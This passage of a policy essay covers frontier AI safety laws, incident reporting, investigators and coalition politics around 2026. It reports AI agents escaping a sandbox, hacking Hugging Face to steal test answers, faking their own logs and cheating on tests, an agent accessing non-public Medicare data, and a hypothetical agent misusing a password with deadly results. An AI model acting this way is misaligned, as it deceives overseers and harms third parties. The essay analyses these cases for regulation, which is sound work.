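Only California's plans are compulsory so far, and a dispute about OpenAI has already exposed a weakness. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In a plan published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI then released three models, the last of them GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It assessed the models under an older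 plan and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, but the Midas Project points out that the older plan has no assessment of loss of control.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. A company that had never promised any tiers would owe nothing. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, and they may rewrite their plans at any time if they publish a justification within 30 days.

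Audits would help with part of this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial stake in the company and must see unredacted documents, and the company must publish the auditor's report with sensitive material removed. An auditor would surely notice missing risk tiers. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own plan, so a company could pass by fully following a weak plan.

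### The European code

The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

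The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's plan of May 2026 covers the same four areas, so the company probably wrote one document to satisfy both California and the EU. Signatories set their own limit on acceptable risk, but they must justify it to the Commission's AI Office and must not release a model that exceeds it. They also generally need outside evaluators.

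The difference is clearest if someone steals a model. Signatories of the code have to report a serious security breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Under the American state laws, a company must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then the weights could have spread widely.

The EU's AI Act also has a gap, because it mainly covers models that companies sell or offer in Europe. It has less power over an unreleased model that an American company uses only internally.

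### The Hugging Face hack

That gap mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and kept the models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Working as a large group of agents, the models got online through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

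METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, KQED reports. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

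Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine whether the state laws would have required a report. All three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and there are four kinds:

1. someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk comes true
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
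4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought a case could be made for deception but doubted that anyone could show the increase in catastrophic risk. On 10 August a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

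METR published its findings later that month. Faked logs are fairly strong evidence of deception, so the case for a duty to report looks stronger now than when Snow testified, but it is still uncertain. That uncertainty is itself a problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government wants incident reports to learn whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. Under these laws, somebody must answer those questions before a report is due.

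### The Medicare portal

In the second, less dramatic incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and accessed non-public data (Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026)). The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age.

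The state laws would not have helped Australia. An agent reading health statistics falls far short of a critical safety incident. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency office, which keeps such reports confidential and has no duty to warn the victim. California's 2002 data breach law handles this better by requiring organisations to tell the people whose data has leaked.

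### How much do these incidents prove?

Both incidents did little damage, and OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards before the hacking test, so the incidents are poor evidence that a catastrophe is close. But they are much better evidence about AI than KitKat's death was about driverless cars, because similar behaviour occurred repeatedly and at several companies. A few months before the hack, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. An agent that bypasses restrictions to finish a task will become more dangerous as it gets better at hacking.

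Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison is quite good, because Three Mile Island also did little physical harm and the same kind of valve had already stuck open in Ohio. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* likewise observes that little about the hack was new, and asks why this one had such an effect. One likely reason is that, unlike METR's earlier findings about cheating on tests, the hack had a named victim, a named culprit and a story that people could follow, which made the risk visible.

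The inquiries were weaker this time. Kemeny's commission worked for the president and examined both the company and its regulator. METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. That covered 18 days and excluded how well the company's safeguards had worked and how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report therefore contains little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, which may reveal more.

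### What politicians proposed next

The hack opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and Wiener's allies had a proposal ready. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed two laws that set up a scheme for independent organisations to check AI systems and a register of AI auditors, but neither law yet requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

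Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature has not passed these proposals.

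Some of these measures fit the incidents much better than others. Testing and reporting during development directly address what happened at OpenAI, because the hack came from an internal test. A shutdown power would have made less difference. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not know what they were doing, and a state agency would have known even less. The cap on self-improvement has almost nothing to do with the hack. It may still be a good idea, since AI researchers have worried about this risk for decades, but it is an older proposal that has been attached to a convenient event, as the restriction on flavoured e-cigarettes was in Massachusetts.

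OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants it strengthened. In August it asked California to require companies to improve security and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one expert suspects this would also hold back competitors that can't afford such measures. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would like its rivals to bear the same cost. OpenAI may therefore be a bootlegger, backing a rule that benefits it, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one. If safeguards are slow and expensive, a company that adopts them alone falls behind, and a rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

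Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November. The headline overstates the commitment, because the review only advised the government to "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and to prepare options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. The government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries can't learn much from them.

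### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but companies can decline to take part.

Two days later a group of House members released a draft that would turn the state approach into national law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page text by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft has the same revenue threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophe as the state laws, and it also relies on safety plans that companies write themselves. Its penalties are much higher, at up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

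In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, a restriction known as preemption. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by today's state laws into a maximum. His objection is strong on timing, because if the draft had been in force in November, California could have done little with its recommendations, even though most of them respond to events that occurred or became public after the draft came out. But national rules would bind every American developer equally, and the draft would let state attorneys general enforce them.

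The Senate's version is more ambitious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This bill, too, would override state laws. In mid-September the senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and had published no text.

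A power to block releases would not have stopped either of the summer's incidents, or at least not the unreleased model's part in the first, because OpenAI's stronger model did its damage before anyone proposed releasing it. Cruz has said he is working on biological and nuclear threats, which specialists also rate as very severe, but these are not what went wrong in 2026.

### Matching the duties to the hazards

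The table compares the main hazards of frontier models with what the three state laws do about them.

| Hazard | What the laws require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | A plan for testing and limiting dangerous abilities, and a summary of results at each release | The company decides what counts as dangerous |
| Loss of control | The same plan, and reports of some incidents | Most incidents count only after death, injury or huge damage |
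| Theft of models | A description of the company's security | No minimum standard, and no report unless somebody is hurt |
| Risky use inside the company | Confidential summaries to the state | Officials have little power to act on them |
| Racing between companies | Nothing directly | A careful company gets no protection from a careless rival |

The laws do very well on the second question, about the size of the hazard. They deal almost entirely with dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, which specialists rated as the most severe hazards. Those ratings may be much too high, but legislators at least focused on the right hazards before any accident prompted them to.

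They do worse on the third, about causes. A company that has to publish its test results may test more carefully, and an engineer who can safely complain may stop a bad decision. These effects are real but indirect. None of the three laws stops a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests, unless the company's plan rules it out. New York's original bill would have prevented such a release.

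It is too early to answer the fourth question, whether total harm is lower. California's law is eleven months old, and if catastrophes are rare, there would probably have been none in that time even without it. Substitution harm looks small, since writing a plan and a few reports is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue and gives customers little reason to switch to a model from elsewhere. Stricter rules could cause more substitution, because anyone can already download capable open-weight models from China and no American rule can recall them.

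The most important gap in the laws is racing. Companies under pressure to release first have less time for every other precaution, and disclosure may do little more than document the race. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their earlier commitments, according to KQED. The laws also do not address the concentration of power in whoever controls the best models. If the federal government lawfully used a frontier model to watch its own citizens, the definition of catastrophic risk would explicitly exclude it.

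### Too weak or too early?

Wiener thinks the hack proved him right. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto set the state back about two years. Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have disputed that wording too. The bill's audits are a better argument for it, because they would have begun in January 2026, months before the hack, and an auditor might have asked how OpenAI monitored agents during tests with the filters off.

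In 2024, members of Congress could reasonably argue for waiting on the grounds that autonomous attacks were hypothetical, but they can't after the summer of 2026. Two of the members who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, say they don't regret it, and Khanna now argues for federal regulation instead. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is fair, although so far the updates have come after the accident.

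A more durable objection to detailed safety standards is that nobody knows quite what to put in them. Engineers in 1979 understood how a reactor worked and could say which instrument the operators had needed, but AI developers can't yet explain why a model cheats on one test and not on another. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. A standard based on today's tests could go out of date within a year and still occupy staff who would otherwise be looking for new problems. Vague duties, which Hochul complained about, also leave companies unsure what to do, because they can't know what a rule against "unreasonable risk" forbids until a court decides.

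This is a good argument against writing today's test methods into law, but it does not apply to incident reports. A company does not need a theory of AI to report that an agent broke into someone else's computer. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments require brief reports of unexpected or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, allow more time for the details, and keep trade secrets confidential. The Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but the law could cover far more incidents than it does now without covering them all.

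By a rough calculation, these laws have to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Suppose that specialists are a hundred times too pessimistic, and the expected toll from AI disasters is about 430 deaths a year, as in the earlier example. If disclosure reduced that by just 1%, it would save about four lives a year, worth around $56 million at the value American regulators use. Ten large developers could then each spend over $5 million a year on compliance before costs exceeded benefits. Nobody knows whether disclosure achieves even 1%, and a rule that delayed useful models by months would have to achieve much more to be worthwhile. But a few more incident reports would cost very little, and OpenAI, which would have to write many of them, has asked for stricter rules than that.

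## How could frontier AI rules be aimed well while the public is angry?

The new US Congress that meets in January 2027 will face a public that wants it to act on AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Such broad agreement makes a law easier to pass but gives legislators little guidance on what the law should require.

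People who want well-aimed rules disagree about which institutions would help lawmakers find the cause of an accident before they choose a remedy. An investigator with a legal right to see the evidence looks like the most valuable new institution, especially if a good bill is ready when it publishes its findings. They also disagree about whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should ally with people who are angry about jobs, chatbots and data centers. An alliance is probably worth the risk if the partners agree on specific rules in advance.

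### An investigator that cannot punish anyone

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its job is to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent another accident. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Because other officials regulate the airlines, the board can blame those officials without implicating itself.

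On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter hit an American Airlines jet near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The next day President Trump suggested that diversity hiring policies were to blame. Six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close a helicopter route that ran too close to the path of landing aircraft, and the FAA did so within days. The NTSB's final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026).

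Congress moved much more slowly. In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill requiring equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, but it failed in the House in February 2026. That month the board complained that a rival House bill left out many of its recommendations, including the one for this equipment (NTSB (2026), *ALERT Act Falls Short*). In July Congress was still in a months-long standoff over competing bills (Shepardson (2026), *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). On 7 December, more than 22 months after the crash, lawmakers announced a new bill requiring the equipment in crowded airspace, and Scripps News reported that Congress was ready to vote on it (Scripps News (2026), *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC*). An investigator can quickly correct a false explanation of an accident, but it can't make a legislature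 act on its findings.

The United States tried to copy the NTSB for computer security in 2022, when the government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute. Two years later the board published a useful investigation of a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no power to demand evidence, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the government dissolved the board while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hack of American telephone companies. A bipartisan bill would now create a review board for both cyber incidents and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*).

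The main objection is capture, where the industry comes to control the people investigating it. The NTSB relies on engineers from airlines and manufacturers because they know the aircraft best. An AI investigator would probably depend on companies even more, since few outsiders have trained a frontier model. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack depended on the company's consent, unlike the Kemeny Commission's inquiry into Three Mile Island.

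Giving investigators a legal right to evidence would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what they need: logs of what the agent did, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools it used. Companies would also have to keep logs that their agents cannot alter, because OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs. Capture would still be a risk, but there is less to gain from influencing an investigator that grants no licences and sets no fines than from influencing a regulator.

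### Reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. A similar failure to pass on a warning contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

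The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report near misses, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have reported instead to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty if a pilot reports a mistake within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Before the 2025 collision, American passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a crash that killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training account for much of this record, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved.

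*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to run the EU's AI incident reporting on the same principles. The proposal would keep reports separate from legal liability and make investigators independent of both companies and regulators. Without independent investigators, according to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

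Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create a milder version. Companies, researchers and campaign groups could send confidential reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would publish a database with the names removed. An event would count if it materially increased the danger to life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody was hurt. This definition is much closer to what a government needs than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. But reporting would be voluntary, and the bill's reporting section offers confidentiality without immunity from penalties.

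Voluntary reporting may also work less well for AI companies than for pilots. Pilots have a strong reason to report dangers because they could die in a crash, but an executive who hides a danger may get a product out first. The most careful companies would then report the most and look the most dangerous. Requiring companies to report serious events, and limiting immunity to honest mistakes they disclose promptly, would reduce that problem. But the public would lose some ability to hold companies to account, because secrecy protects careless companies as well as honest ones.

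Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. Before the Washington collision, the FAA left the route open even though its data showed that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other near Reagan airport 85 times in just over three years.

Incident reporting has a problem in AI that it does not have in aviation. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that if developers must report every time a model escapes from a test, reports can fall for two reasons. A developer may have trained the model to stop trying, or accidentally trained it to try only when nobody is watching. A fall in reports could therefore be good or very bad news. The commentary concludes that governments should start collecting reports now, while models still misbehave in ways that people can easily detect.

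### A bill in the drawer

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wants Congress to set rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). If Congress doesn't, the next best thing is to have a finished bill ready. Specialists can work out definitions and costs while few people are paying attention, and legislators can pass the bill when the public demands action. The 1938 drug law and the GDPR both benefited from drafts written before the outcry.

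The Hugging Face hack was a small test of this idea. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on a draft they had published seven weeks earlier. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill improved on the draft by cutting the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and by counting a loss of control as an incident even if it hurt nobody. The bill therefore addresses the hack fairly directly, although it gives nobody the power to investigate and drops the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

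Within days of OpenAI's admission, two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A kill switch is easy to picture, but, like the shutdown power proposed in California, it would have made little difference to the hack. A less striking part of the bill would probably help more. It would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve model weights and activity data for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

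The objection to preparing bills in advance is that it favours large companies and well-funded advocacy groups, which can afford lawyers in quiet years. People who have not yet suffered the harm have no organisation. A prepared bill may also address an older worry instead of the harm that angered the public. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI and develop options for government control, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The worry may be justified, but a hack on a website is weak evidence about whether the government should own AI companies.

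Publishing drafts early gives critics time to find such mismatches. Bills still pending lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January, but sponsors can reintroduce the same text within a day.

### Rules that expire

Roberta Romano's proposal to let crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them has worked at least once. The provision the NSA used to collect phone records in bulk expired on 1 June 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks. The deadline forced Congress to vote, and on 2 June it passed a law ending the programme.

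But John Coffee's objection that a good rule may expire once the public loses interest has also proved right. From 2007 the federal government required chemical plants with especially dangerous materials to secure them against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote, and the programme lapsed. No attack had occurred to make the public angry. Rules against AI catastrophes would be vulnerable in the same way, because if they worked, it would look as if the danger had never existed.

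Some AI proposals attach the expiry date to an odd part of the law. A federal draft would require large developers to hire licensed private organisations to check them twice a year (Roll Call, 2026). But the federal center that licenses these organisations would lose its powers three years after the law passed (ArcaMax). Congress would then have to act just to keep the center supervising the inspectors.

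A time limit makes more sense for Connecticut's experiment with private verification, because nobody knows yet whether it works. From 2027 to 2030, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Basic duties such as reporting incidents should stay in force while under review. If legislators want an expiry date in a federal law, they could attach it to the ban on state rules, so that states would regain their power if Congress did not act.

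### Can anyone shield an agency from politics?

Some legislators try to protect regulators from the politicians in office by giving an agency's leaders fixed terms, forbidding the president to dismiss them without good cause, and sometimes letting the agency raise its own money. Central banks have the best record with this design. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth.

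Nuclear safety is a less encouraging example. In 1979, members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had legal protection from dismissal by the president, yet the agency had treated the weaknesses behind Three Mile Island as unimportant. Such protection does not prevent complacency, and it may leave an agency more open to influence from the industry it deals with every day.

American law has also removed most of this protection. Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and later another member, Todd Inman, who called his firing a "political hit job". Fortune (2026) reported that the five-seat board then listed three members and had more than 1,000 open cases. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC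 member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). On 31 October a court applied that ruling to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's lawsuits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

The Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continues. Bomboy notes that the chief justice cited a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AI agency could not claim such a tradition.

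The democratic argument for the June ruling is that voters can remove a president who regulates badly but cannot remove a commissioner. This matters for AI because deciding who bears a risk, and for whose benefit, is partly a question of values. The argument is weaker for an investigator, since voters have no special authority over whether a chatbot or a faulty password caused an accident. Congress can still establish an investigator by law, set its duties and budget, and require it to publish its findings. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the NTSB has such a law and has lasted about sixty years, while the cyber board had none and lasted three. The ruling does not bind state agencies or foreign governments, so they can also go further.

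### A hypothetical incident in January 2027

In a hypothetical incident on 14 January 2027, ambulance dispatch software in three states fails for nine hours, and 30 people die waiting. Local hospitals have recently introduced a chatbot that gives patients medical advice. Millions of people watch a video of the chatbot telling a man with chest pain to rest, and by the weekend most of them blame it for the deaths.

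An AI agent caused the failure, and the chatbot had nothing to do with it. An AI company had told the agent to speed up some slow software. The agent found a password belonging to the firm that supplies the ambulance system and changed a setting there to finish its task. The company's monitoring program raised an alert, but nobody read it. Two months earlier, a rival's agent had used a stolen password in the same way without hurting anyone, and the rival had fixed the problem quietly.

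Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year of another failure like this, so the expected harm is three deaths a year. Suppose also that the hospital chatbot saves 20 people a year by persuading them to call an ambulance sooner.

With no investigator and no drafted bill, the legislature hears from grieving families and from an executive who says the company is still looking into what happened. Within a month, legislators ban medical chatbots and require a kill switch. The switch would not have helped, because nobody knew the agent needed to be stopped. The expected toll rises to 23 deaths a year, including three from ambulance failures and 20 that the chatbot would have prevented.

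Having a bill on incident reports and outside audits already drafted helps a little. The legislature passes it quickly, and it prevents one of the three expected deaths. But nobody has disproved the story about the chatbot, so members add the ban as an amendment.

If there is an investigator but no drafted bill, officials collect the logs in the first week and announce in the fourth week that the chatbot played no part. The ban fails. The full report comes out in November, when the public is angry about something else, and no law passes.

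When the legislature has both the early finding and the drafted bill, it rejects the ban in February because of the finding and passes the bill without the ban. The bill also requires the regulator to answer each of the investigator's recommendations within 90days, as the US transport department must do for the NTSB. The regulator can then require separate passwords, and staff to read alerts, without waiting for a second law. These measures prevent another death a year.

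| Expected deaths a year (hypothetical) | No drafted bill | Drafted bill |
|---|---|---|
| **No investigator** | 23 | 22 |
| **Investigator** | 3 | 1 |

Most of the investigator's value here comes from stopping a harmful ban, so the result depends heavily on the 20 lives the chatbot saves. If the chatbot were useless, the ban would do no harm, and an investigator without a bill would achieve nothing either. If the chatbot had caused the deaths, more people could have died during the four-week wait for a finding. A short suspension during the investigation would limit that danger, provided it ended when investigators cleared the product. A system for reporting near misses might have saved the original 30 people too, because the company would have learned of its rival's mistake in November.

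Congress has taken a small step towards getting advice faster. In November 2026, 26 House members founded a caucus that will bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after AI incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In the hypothetical case, its members would have heard from the company's engineers sooner, but they would still have had to rely on the company's account of what the logs contained.

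### The case for joining the backlash

An investigator cannot supply votes, and few people choose a candidate because of an argument about a model's ability to deceive its developer. Many will vote over a lost job, a chatbot their child uses or an electricity bill. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect such a remote event with their own lives. Based on a test of messages on 1,063 people, it recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. A survey can show which messages worry people, but not whether they help get a sound law through a legislature.

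Senator Bernie Sanders already combines the causes. He called for a halt to new data centers in December 2025, and he now wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Newsweek reports that he told CNN AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterm elections.

Several groups that focus on catastrophic risk have also found partners. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm signed a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Such partners can help outweigh lobbying by the few companies that would bear most of the cost of strict rules.

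### The case against

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2025 that safety advocates should not build a mass movement, because they cannot control what it later demands and may lose the trust of policymakers who valued their technical advice. The history of nuclear power supports his point about control. Many people joined the anti-nuclear movement out of reasonable fear of accidents, and Germany ended up closing reactors while coal plants kept running.

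Data center bans could have the same problem. A local ban moves the computers to another town, and a national one would treat a frontier training run and a hospital's scheduling system alike. People who want to slow AI down by any means might accept these drawbacks. For people who want safer models, a ban would use up public support without changing how developers test those models.

A loud campaign may also provoke a counter-reaction. Smalley notes that seven of the 26 founders of the House caucus are Republicans, and they might leave if AI safety began to look like a left-wing campaign against business. But staying quiet offers limited protection. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which specialists had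 shaped before the backlash reached its height.

Some of the people whom safety groups want as allies are suspicious too. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in 2023 that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe weaken these potential allies' causes.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

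*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and false information, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

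Headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce belief that AI could cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

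In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites their work to argue that different fears about AI usually reinforce each other.

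The experiments measured what people think just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how talk of catastrophe affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can rate every risk as serious, but a legislature has limited hearing days and an agency has a limited budget. Many Americans could have worried about both waste sites and radon, for example, but the EPA still put far more effort into the waste sites.

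The opposite could also happen in an alliance, with campaigns about jobs and children pushing catastrophic risk off the agenda. The September letter is mildly reassuring, because the safety groups gained allies without giving up their own priorities. Its twenty organisations asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They mentioned chatbot rules for children only among several other measures that deserve attention, and did not mention jobs or data centers.

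A bargain in the Senate would test the alliance much harder. Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which gave parents' groups less reason to oppose the rest of it. Senators could similarly offer strict chatbot rules in exchange for letting companies set their own standards for frontier models, and the letter doesn't commit its signatories to refuse such a deal.
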